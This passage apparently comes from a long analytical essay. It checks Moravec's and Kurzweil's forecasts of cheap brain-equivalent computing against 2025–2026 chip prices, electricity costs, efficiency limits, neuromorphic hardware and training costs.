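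The two versions also show the rate of progress he was counting on. In 1999 an Apple iBook provided more than 500 MIPS for $1,600, and in 2008 a MacBook provided about 10,000 for $1,099. Computing per dollar had grown 29-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. Getting from the iBook to 100 million MIPS for $1,000 takes about 18 doublings, or one every 1.6 to 2.2 years over 30 to 40 years. The 1999 article put the pace of the 1990s at one doubling a year, but its forecast did not require that pace to continue.

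Moravec's forecasts for robots were less accurate. In both versions of the article, he expected human-sized robots to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage by 2010. In 1999 he thought such a robot would need a "lizardlike" 5,000 MIPS. In 2008, when ordinary desktop computers already had twice that, he raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS. No such robot was on the market in 2010, although the computers had arrived on schedule.

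### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil's best-known early forecast, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), was that in 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would roughly match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) adjusts the price to about $6,000 and compares the forecast with an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and reached 11 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It concludes that he was too optimistic by a factor of about 1,000.

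The blogger also rejects the idea that brains produce minds, and an iMac is a poor choice for cheap arithmetic. But the result is much the same with data-centre chips. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300 as 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which implies that the P100 provided about 2.4 × 10^9 16-bit FLOP/s per 2025 dollar. Consumer prices have almost doubled since 1999, so Kurzweil's $4,000 is about $7,800 in 2025 money. That would have bought about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2016, a thousandth of his target, and 7 × 10^14 at the end of 2025, about one-thirtieth of it.

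In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil showed how he arrived at the speed:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The essay predicts that computing power equal to one human brain will cost $1,000 "around the year 2023" and one cent "around the year 2037". For all human brains together, counted as ten billion, it predicts a cost of $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059. The essay is not entirely consistent, because a later passage predicts that personal computers will match the brain "around 2020".

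A timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche has a lower target of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020. It has $1,000 buying a machine a thousand times as powerful as the brain by 2030. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Reaching the 2030 level from there would take almost 17 doublings in five years, or one every three and a half months.

Kurzweil's estimate depends heavily on his rate of 200 calculations per connection per second. Neurons probably fire about once a second or less on average. At one calculation per connection per second, his multiplication gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure.

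### Schmidhuber, Bell and Gray

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has made similar forecasts since the 2000s. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he assumed that computers get about 1,000 times faster per decade. He expected some to match a brain by 2015 and single machines to approach the power of all human brains between 2030 and 2040. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he lowered the rate to a factor of ten every five years, a doubling time of 1.5 years instead of one, and put cheap networks the size of a human cortex 25 years away. Malinga (2022), in *Computational evolution leads to smarter AI*, reports that he expected small devices with the brain's computing power "very soon" and devices equal to all human brains 50 years later. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, matching ten billion brains would take 10^25 FLOP/s, and the chips would cost $114 trillion at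 end-of-2025 prices, which puts the 2030–2040 date out of reach.

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, the computer engineers Bell and Gray (1997) predicted slower progress. They used an existing estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and stores 10 terabytes, and thought computers could match this by 2047, perhaps as wearable assistants. A single H100 already reaches that speed, but it isn't wearable and has less than a hundredth of the memory.

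### The forecasts at current prices

Moravec's and Kurzweil's targets differ by a factor of 200, so one forecast can be right and the other wrong for the same chips. This table shows what each target would cost at the rates worked out earlier for data-centre chips and the RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Hardware and type of operation | Moravec's 10^14 | Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, end of 2025, 16-bit | $1,140 | $229,000 |
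| Average AI chip, end of 2025, 8-bit | $570 | $114,000 |
| Google TPU v6e, 16-bit | $440 | $89,000 |
| Google TPU v6e, 8-bit | $220 | $44,000 |
| RTX 4090, general-purpose circuits | $1,940 | $388,000 |
| RTX 4090, matrix circuits, 16-bit | $480 | $97,000 |
| RTX 4090, matrix circuits, 8-bit | $240 | $48,000 |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | $120 | $24,000 |

Moravec's forecast holds up in every row. The highest price is about twice his $1,000, but consumer prices have also about doubled since 1998, so even that is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Kurzweil's price is too low by a factor of 229 on the average AI chip at 16 bits, and by a factor of 24 in the most favourable row. His 2023 date is wrong for every choice of precision and graphics card, though adjusting for inflation would reduce the error by a little under half.

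Kurzweil should arguably be judged by the lower rows, because his essay assumes that from 2000 on, most calculations will be the kind that neural networks need, and that these will cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. Chip designers have since built circuits for such calculations. On the RTX 4090, they are four times as fast as the general-purpose circuits at 16 bits, eight times as fast at 8 bits, and 16 times as fast if the chip can also skip zeros. These gains are large but well short of the factor of 100 that the essay assumes.

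For Moravec's MIPS, by contrast, the fairest row is probably the one for general-purpose circuits. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but at only 1,000 MIPS as a general-purpose machine, and matrix circuits, like Deep Blue's chess chips, are very fast at one thing. Even the general-purpose circuits reach full speed only on work that splits into thousands of parallel parts. In the commentary that Hanson opened in 1998, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen objected that a machine with human-level performance need not be general-purpose. He guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for other tasks. Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware "may be fleeting", but the rise of GPUs and TPUs supports Clemmensen's view.

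The brain estimate was also in dispute. Another commenter, Anders Sandberg, counted about 10^14 links between small columns of cortical cells, each carrying 100 spikes a second, and got 10^16 instructions per second. At that figure, the hardware would cost $114,000 today, and Moravec too would have missed by two orders of magnitude. He succeeded in forecasting the price of 10^14 operations per second, but nobody has confirmed the estimate that equates that speed with a brain.

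Moravec's forecast was much less accurate for his second target, memory. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, and observed that computers had always had about one megabyte for each MIPS. By that rule, a chip with 10^15 FLOP/s should have 1,000 terabytes. The largest memory on any single GPU in 2025 was 288 gigabytes, several thousand times less. Storing one byte per synapse in fast memory costs at least $17 million, so his $1,000 forecast was too low for memory by more than four orders of magnitude.

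### Why Kurzweil's curve was too steep

Kurzweil did not simply extend a constant rate. He modelled speed per dollar as proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers. That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed per dollar multiplied by the money spent on computing. If W is knowledge and spending grows exponentially, then

dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W

Without the term e^(at), this would be ordinary exponential growth. With it, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. To fit the machines of the twentieth century, Kurzweil used this curve, in which y is the year:

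calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023 the formula gives 1.1 × 10^16, and it passes 2 × 10^16 before the end of that year. For 2025 it gives 5 × 10^16, whereas $1,000 actually bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The formula's doubling time falls from 1.2 years in 2001 to 0.9 years in 2023 and less than 0.8 years in 2037. Starting from the curve's own value for 2001, computing per dollar doubled about 14 times by the end of 2025, while the curve required 23 doublings. That is about one doubling every 1.7 years, close to the long-run average since 1940, so the rate of improvement did not speed up.

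Recent spending on AI provides a rough test of whether more money speeds up progress. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. If money speeds up progress, price-performance should have improved unusually fast in this period, but it grew at about its historical rate. This counts against the mechanism but doesn't refute it, because three years is a short time for new knowledge to reach the market and AI chips are only part of all spending on computing.

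Kurzweil was also counting on a new type of hardware, but none has replaced the silicon transistor so far. His favourite candidate was three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

The slower rate also undermines his claim that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. The factor of 200 between his target and Moravec's makes a difference of about seven years on his curve, but 13 to 19 years at doubling times of 1.7 to 2.46 years. For the computing power he estimates for one brain to cost one cent in 2037, its price would have to fall 23-million-fold in about 11 years, halving every five or six months.

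### Recalculated dates

Starting the cost formula from the price at the end of 2025 gives new dates. Each cell in the last three columns shows two waits, the first for a doubling time of 1.7 years and the second for 2.46 years, the unrounded figure for the 470 GPU models.

| FLOP/s | Chip price, end of 2025 | Years to $1,000 | Years to $1 | Years to one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $114 | Already cheaper | 12 / 17 | 23 / 33 |
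| 10^15 | $11,400 | 6 / 9 | 23 / 33 | 34 / 50 |
| 10^17 | $1.1 million | 17 / 25 | 34 / 50 | 46 / 66 |
| 10^21 | $11 billion | 40 / 58 | 57 / 82 | 68 / 99 |

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, as Carlsmith thought more likely than not, that much computing power would cost $1,000 between about 2032 and 2035 and one cent between about 2060 and 2075. With Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the ranges are about 2039 to 2045 for $1,000 and about 2067 to 2086 for one cent. His forecast of 2023 for the $1,000 brain would then be 16 to 22 years too early, and his forecast of 2037 for the one-cent brain 30 to 49 years too early.

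The wait for a $1,000 brain depends mostly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. For an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the choice of doubling time changes the wait by three years, while a tenfold error in the estimate changes it by six to eight years. The one-cent date depends more on the doubling time. That choice alone moves the date by 15 years, and both resulting dates depend on a trend measured over a decade or two continuing for several more decades.

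The wait for a $1,000 brain also depends on the starting price. A consumer graphics card that does 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers already costs only about $2,400, and that price would fall to $1,000 in two or three years. If the whole data centre is counted, the starting price is $50,000 or more for each chip of that speed, and the wait would be at least 10 to 14 years, even if buildings and power supplies got cheaper as fast as chips do.

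Nobody would probably make and sell a one-cent computer as a separate device. The figure makes more sense as a share of a bigger machine, in which $10,000 of hardware does the work of a million brains. By then electricity, which none of these prices include, would cost far more than the chips.

### Which price matters

Moravec needed the $1,000 brain because he thought a machine had to be cheaper than a person. But $1,000 spread over three years of continuous work is only four cents an hour, far below almost any human wage. Grace's figure of $1 million for a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker comes to $38 an hour over the same period. A machine that replaced a $5-an-hour worker would still be worth about $130,000.

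The next table converts the brain estimates into hourly costs. The middle column spreads the purchase price of the chips over three years of continuous use. The last column uses the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

| FLOP/s | Chips bought, per hour | H100s rented, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 4 cents | 27 cents |
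| 10^15 | 43 cents | $2.74 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $8.70 | $55 |
| 10^17 | $43 | $274 |
| 10^21 | $435,000 | $2.7 million |

At full speed, a $50 wage pays for about 10^17 FLOP/s from owned chips or 2 × 10^16 from rented ones. At 40% utilisation, it pays for 5 × 10^16 or 7 × 10^15. The break-even point today is therefore around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, above Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures and close to Kurzweil's. A detailed emulation would need far more, and a model that must keep every synapse in fast memory would cost much more than these estimates, which cover only arithmetic.

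At the start of 2023, 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s cost about $570,000 in chips. That was 570 times the $1,000 Kurzweil predicted, but already less than the $1 million at which Grace expected someone to build the machine. The year he predicted was therefore reasonable for a computer that could compete with a well-paid worker, but much too early for one that a household could buy.

Moravec may have had a household product in mind. He wanted to build robots for a mass market, and in *Rise of the Robots* he wrote of bringing consumer machines down from $10,000 to $1,000. If a robot will sit idle most of the day, its brain has to be cheap enough for an appliance. An office or data centre can use the same hardware day and night, so it can afford to pay far more.

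His experience of research budgets also gave him little reason to expect a rich sponsor. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book, Moravec (1998) describes how AI researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Computer prices fell as fast as budgets shrank, so the researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS for 30 years.

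David Villa, another participant in the exchange with Hanson, thought that a $20 million machine would be worth building anyway, because it would settle whether human-level AI was possible. He thought a somewhat larger machine might exceed human intelligence and then design cheap successors. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that only a small circle of people expected it to pay off. He preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

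A $20 million machine would have been a bad investment as a replacement for one worker, because it would have cost $760 an hour over three years. But a company can develop a model on expensive hardware and sell the use of it to millions of customers, which is how AI companies now justify spending billions of dollars on chips. These companies care about the cost of an hour's work, regardless of the size of the computer that does it.

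If Moravec's estimate of the brain is right, the price of computing by that measure stopped being the obstacle some time ago. Grace converted his 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and calculated that this much computing cost about $3 an hour in 2015, and that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. If hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". In 2015 no program could do an hour of skilled human work with $3 of computing.

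## What energy adds to the cost

The hourly costs of owned chips in the previous section leave out electricity. With today's hardware, electricity adds about a fifth to the price of the chips, which hardly changes the comparison with a wage. It matters much more for the one-cent brain, because a machine that costs a cent to buy could cost hundreds of times as much to run.

### The power a brain-scale machine draws

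The human brain runs on about 20 watts. NVIDIA lists 40,000 of its current Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including the power for servers, networks and cooling. Each GPU has a peak speed of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so 10^15 FLOP/s takes 625 watts, 31 times as much as the brain.

An H100 GPU alone draws 700 watts for about 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server raises peak power by 53%, the equipment that connects servers raises that total by 14%, and cooling and electrical losses raise the new total by 40%. Together these multiply the GPU's power by 2.44, to about 1,700 watts, which is as much as 85 human brains use at 20 watts each.

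Using lower-precision numbers narrows the gap. By NVIDIA's figures, 10^15 operations per second take 143 watts at 8 bits, the precision Carlsmith guessed was adequate, and 71 watts at 4 bits. The gap would widen again if matching the brain requires more than 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the same 16-bit hardware would draw 62,500 watts.

Epoch AI uses an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in its model of a large American data centre. At that price, an hour of 10^15 FLOP/s costs:

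Rubin: 0.625 kilowatts × 8.34 cents = 5 cents

H100: 1.7 kilowatts × 8.34 cents = 14 cents

The brain's 20 watts would cost a sixth of a cent an hour. The chips themselves cost 26 cents an hour if the end-of-2025 average of $11,400 is spread over five years (43,800 hours). Most of the chips sold at that time were Blackwells, which came out between the H100 and Rubin, so their electricity probably costs between 5 and 14 cents an hour.

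Electricity is a smaller share of the cost when the rest of the data centre is counted along with the chips. In Epoch AI's model, the total is $8.5 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment, including servers, buildings and the cost of capital. The equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to the energy it uses. Electricity then costs about $590,000 a year per megawatt, or 7% of the total. If the servers lasted only three years, the total would rise to about $13 million and electricity's share would fall below 5%.

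Keeping every synapse in fast memory makes the power bill much larger. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, the same as the Blackwell Ultra, so holding the weights still takes about 350 to 7,000 GPUs. At full power they would use roughly $70 to $1,500 of electricity an hour, though they would draw less if they spent most of their time waiting for data.

Moving data also takes more energy than arithmetic does. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energies of about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^−13 joules) for a 16-bit operation and 5,000 femtojoules for reading a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as using it in one operation. A chip that serves many users can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, but a chip that models one brain has no other users to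 share it. If 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second and each requires a one-byte weight from main memory, the reading alone takes 40 kilowatts.

The brain also uses far more power for communication than for computation, though it uses much less power overall. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, of which 1.67 go to communication and 0.05 to computation.

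### Will electricity overtake the hardware?

How energy's share of the cost changes depends on whether chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years since then. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years.

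Epoch AI still put the gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year in November 2026. It also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year. The change from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026 could support either figure. The power needed for 10^15 FLOP/s fell 2.8-fold at 16 bits, halving every 2.7 years, and about sixfold at 8 bits, halving every year and a half. This comparison is rough because it applies an overhead based on Blackwell servers to the H100 and the manufacturer's planning figure to Rubin, so data centres with less overhead may account for part of the gain.

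So far, the cost of electricity has not risen relative to the cost of hardware. Epoch AI finds that the watts drawn per dollar spent on chips have stayed roughly flat, because chips' energy efficiency and their performance per dollar have improved at similar rates.

Small differences between the rates at which chip prices and power use fall matter over decades, though. Over five years, 10^15 FLOP/s on Rubin uses about $2,280 of electricity, a fifth of the $11,400 for chips. If chip prices halve every 1.7 years and power use halves every 2.7, electricity will cost as much as the chips in about 11 years. If power use halves every 2.1 years instead, that takes more than 20 years. And if chip prices halve only every 2.5 years, it takes most of a century with the slower fall in power use and never happens with the faster one.

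Electricity would add modestly to the cost of the $1,000 brain. Chips capable of 10^15 FLOP/s would fall to $1,000 between about 2032 and 2035, and five years of electricity to run them would then add $130 to $490 at these rates.

At Rubin's efficiency, running 10^15 FLOP/s uses one cent of electricity every 12 minutes. For a one-cent brain to run for five years on one cent of electricity, chips would have to become about 230,000 times more efficient. That would take 37 to 48 years at recent rates, about as long as the 34 to 50 years it would take for the chip's price to fall to one cent if the price trend continues. But efficiency has physical limits that don't apply to the price of making a chip.

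### The Landauer limit

The most general of these limits concerns the erasure of information. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it (setting it to 0 whatever it was before) leaves one possible state where there were two. Its entropy, which measures the number of possible states, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T they do this by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin:

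1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^−21 joules) = 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10^22 for the same power is more than twice as high. It implies 1.25 × 10^−21 joules per bit, which is less than kT ln 2 at any temperature a living brain could have.

Converting erasures to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits a useful operation erases. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. For each 16-bit operation, an H100 uses over 200 million times the Landauer energy, the minimum needed to erase one bit. Such an operation erases many bits, so the chip's actual gap from the limit is somewhat smaller.

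Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records why Christiano does not think the assumption gives a strict bound. The Landauer limit applies only to erasure. A reversible computer, whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, need not erase anything, because it can clear its intermediate results by running the calculation backwards. Christiano thinks the extra steps this takes are "not that bad" and that most of the difficulty lies in building the hardware. He believes good enough hardware could do extremely complex computations with almost no erasures. If proteins could multiply matrices directly, for example, the Landauer limit would require only that those multiplications be reversible, and they would be just as useful for deep learning.

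He nevertheless doubts that the brain works this way. An ordinary computer can use energy to force its parts into a known state before the next step. A reversible computer can't, so its design has to work whatever state each relevant particle is in. Christiano expects physicists, chemists and computer engineers to find it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than one bit per useful FLOP.

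Christiano is very confident, on biological grounds, that 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to replicate what the brain does. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith estimated that the brain uses at most 10^20 of these molecules a second. Christiano would be willing to bet that the equivalent of a FLOP takes at least ten of them. This bet depends on his judgement of how efficient biological machinery can be, so someone who thinks evolution found a much more efficient method could reject it.

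### How much better conventional chips can get

A practical chip reaches its limits long before Landauer's. Ho and colleagues estimated where those limits lie for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up the two main uses of energy in a 4-bit operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²

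A minimal circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth, or 30, switch at each step. A real chip also needs control circuitry, so the estimate ranges from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. It uses 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch, which is above the Landauer limit, because a transistor running at that limit would make too many errors.

Wires are probably the bigger problem. Their capacitance per metre, which determines how much charge they take, has not improved meaningfully in 10 to 20 years. Lowering the voltage would help most. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the most optimistic value in the estimate is 0.1 volts, which would cut the energy needed to charge a wire 49-fold. But at voltages that low, transistors leak current and become hard to switch off.

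Sampling from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The work of multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, and the true limit is equally likely to be higher or lower. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the efficiency of an H100.

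A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. If chips improved by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, they would achieve the full gain by about 2038, or by about 2043 at the slower rate.

Katti and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that current systems are approaching a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation. They credit this figure partly to Ho and colleagues, whose own central estimate is about 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16. A Rubin data centre already uses less than 100, at 71 femtojoules per 4-bit operation including cooling. Energy use per operation can probably fall further than Katti and colleagues suggest.

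However, Ho and colleagues' estimate may be too optimistic for brain simulations. It assumes that the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits are typical, so it leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory outside the chip.

The table applies it to several values of brain-equivalent computation. All figures are for 16-bit numbers, and the last column covers the chips alone.

| FLOP/s | Power at a Rubin site | Electricity per hour | Power at the estimated CMOS limit |
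|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 63 watts | 0.5 cents | 0.3 watts |
| 10^15 | 625 watts | 5 cents | 3.4 watts |
| 10^17 | 63 kilowatts | $5.20 | 340 watts |
| 10^21 | 625 megawatts | $52,000 | 3.4 megawatts |

If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, conventional chips could eventually do it on less power than the brain uses. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, they would need 17 times the brain's power even at their estimated efficiency limit.

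A one-cent chip that matched the brain's computation and drew 3.4 watts would use about $12 of electricity over five years, some 1,200 times the price of the chip. With 4-bit numbers, the electricity would cost 78 cents. Brain-scale computing could therefore cost a cent in total, including electricity, only if a successor replaces conventional chips, electricity becomes far cheaper, or the brain performs well below 10^15 operations per second.

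### Neuromorphic and analogue chips

Ho and colleagues left several technologies out of their estimate, including reversible logic, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside their memory. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, use analogue circuits and in-memory computing to varying degrees. Their artificial neurons sit next to the memory that holds their weights, and many designs communicate only through spikes, so they move little data when few neurons are firing.

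Katti and colleagues compare several of these chips with the H100. What counts as one operation differs slightly from chip to chip, so small differences in the last column mean little.

| Chip | Design | Trillion operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Digital, spiking | 33.9 | 2.26 | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital, spiking | 4.6 | 0.72 | 6.4 |
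| HERMES (IBM), low precision | Analogue, computes in memory | 63.1 | 6.49 | 9.8 |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | Part analogue, spiking | 0.052 | 5.6 | 0.009 |
| H100 | GPU | 3,958 | 700 | 5.7 |

The best of them, Loihi 2, is less than three times as efficient as the H100 if the GPU can skip zeros, as its rating assumes, and about five times as efficient if it can't. Both figures are far below a hundredfold gain, and newer GPUs have closed much of the gap. With cooling included, a whole Rubin site performs 7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, nearly half of what Loihi 2 achieves as a bare chip.

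Chips organised like the brain do not match its efficiency either. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and uses 65 milliwatts. Holding 10^14 synapses, the lowest estimate for the brain, would take about 390,000 TrueNorth chips. They would draw about 25 kilowatts, more than a thousand times the brain's power, not counting the equipment needed to connect them.

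Katti and colleagues think software is the main obstacle for digital neuromorphic chips. Spiking networks are hard to train, the programming tools are immature, and few commercial tasks suit them. Researchers have so far demonstrated only small-scale systems, such as one that steers an insect-sized drone with a Loihi chip and another that recognises routes through vegetation the way ants do. Katti and colleagues expect such chips to be used in robots and sensors, and think racks of them are unlikely to appear alongside GPUs in data centres soon.

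Analogue chips instead save energy by doing a neural network's multiplications and additions in the memory that stores its weights, so the weights don't have to move. HERMES stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny piece of material. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. But the conductances vary from cell to cell and are hard to set accurately. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable arrays of this type store about a million parameters, and that no chip has reached 100 million. Storing 10^14 synapses at one parameter each would therefore take more than a million chips.

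### Mortal computation

In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed accepting this variation between devices and letting each one learn to work with its own defects, an idea he called mortal computation. In an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware, so any other machine can run a copy. But the weights that an imprecise analogue device has learned would be useful only to that device and would be lost when it failed. In return, Hinton hoped, the hardware would be cheap to make and could run very large networks on a few watts.

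The standard method of training neural networks needs an exact model of the calculation the hardware performs, which a mortal machine would not provide. Hinton therefore suggested a learning rule that doesn't need such a model, and tested it on small image-recognition problems. He ran the tests on ordinary digital computers, so they provide little evidence of how much energy a mortal machine would save.

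Another objection is that mortal machines could not share the cost of training the way copies of a conventional model do. Each would have to learn its skills separately, from data or from a machine that already had them. Saving a few cents on electricity could hardly pay for that training unless learning became very cheap.

### Hardware for a single model

A less radical approach keeps the digital circuits but gives up the ability to change the program. Wright and colleagues describe HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas with one language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, wired in at the factory. It reportedly produces around 10,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per second for each user, about ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power.

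This is the most advanced demonstration of the alternatives, since it runs a complete model that people already use. But the model is small, with about one parameter for every 12,500 synapses in the low estimate for the brain. Wiring in the weights also doesn't eliminate all the memory traffic. The chip still has to store and fetch intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, because these change with every conversation.

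Another group has designed a chip that encodes the weights in the routes of its metal wires, and predicts it would be about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Wright and colleagues propose going further by having the material do the whole calculation. In their main example, light passes through a block of glass whose fine structure holds the parameters, and a detector reads the result on the other side. They think such devices could hold 10^15 or even 10^18 parameters, and that some could get around the Landauer limit. These are still rough calculations, and major research problems remain.

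They argue for trying partly because of memory. Reading the weights of a model with 10^18 one-byte parameters just once would take 90 days at a trillion bits per second. A machine that computes where the weights are stored would not have to read them at all.

Fixed hardware has a shorter useful life. Developers release new models about once a year, and a chip that is obsolete after one year must cost a fifth as much as one that lasts five years to match its hourly cost. Lower power use alone would not make up for this. In Epoch AI's data-centre model, cutting the electricity bill tenfold reduces total costs by only about 6%, although the site would also need less cooling and a smaller grid connection. HC1's speed is a bigger advantage, because doing more work per chip lowers every other cost per unit of work. An emulation that has to learn could use this approach only if it stored its changing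 synapses in ordinary memory.

### How many machines the grid can run

Electricity for one machine at 10^15 FLOP/s is affordable now and will remain so, but power supply could limit how many of these machines can run. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. At Rubin's efficiency, that much power would run 48 million machines of that speed. A machine for each of the world's eight billion people would take 5,000 gigawatts, compared with the 160 gigawatts their brains use.

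Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, close to the 120 gigawatts that all US industry averaged in 2025. He thinks supply will probably keep up, because energy is cheap compared with chips, and a company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the energy. When grid connections were slow, xAI installed gas turbines and had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Data centres could also partly shut down when demand peaks. Cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% this way would free 76 gigawatts of existing capacity, although the technical problems are considerable.

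The growth of individual data centres supports him so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At Rubin's efficiency, 100 gigawatts would run 160 million machines at 10^15 FLOP/s, but only 1.6 million at 10^17 and 160 at 10^21. At the highest estimates of the brain's computation, power supply would therefore limit the number of machines even if the chips were free.

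## Training: the cost of producing the software

Even with cheap chips and electricity, a computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s needs suitable software to be intelligent. The need for software is an old objection to forecasts based on hardware, and Moravec and Kurzweil both answered it. Moravec expected companies to develop robot software in stages, with sales of each generation paying for the next. Kurzweil expected researchers to scan the brain in detail and copy its methods.

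Neither of them put a price on this work. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in his 2022 essay *Bio Anchors* that Moravec left out the training phase. Moravec had imagined that factory computers would do the training, but he based his dates only on the price of the computer inside the robot.

### Growing up as a training run

Machine learning makes it possible to estimate the cost of producing the software. A developer starts with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond loosely to synapse weights, have random values. The network processes an example, and a training program measures the error in the output and changes each parameter slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, the network can do things that nobody knew how to program by hand. Each step takes a known number of FLOP, so the developer can calculate the total and price it like any other computing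 job.

In his survey for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith pointed out that a forecast that includes training accounts for some of the difficulty of creating the software. It cannot account for all of it, because training also requires a suitable network, suitable data and a method that finds good parameter values, and more chips do not guarantee any of these.

The simplest estimate treats growing up as a training run. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allowed 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to get from infancy to peak productivity:

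10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

With H100s at 40% utilisation and the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, a lifetime of computation costs:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours

694,000 × $2.74 = $1.9 million

A brain has to do this work in sequence, but a developer can divide it among many chips. With 10,000 H100s, it would take about three days. The cost rises in proportion to the estimate of the brain's computation.

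| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Lifetime total, FLOP | H100 hours at 40% utilisation | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 7,000 | $19,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.9 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 70 million | $190 million |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 700 billion | $1.9 trillion |

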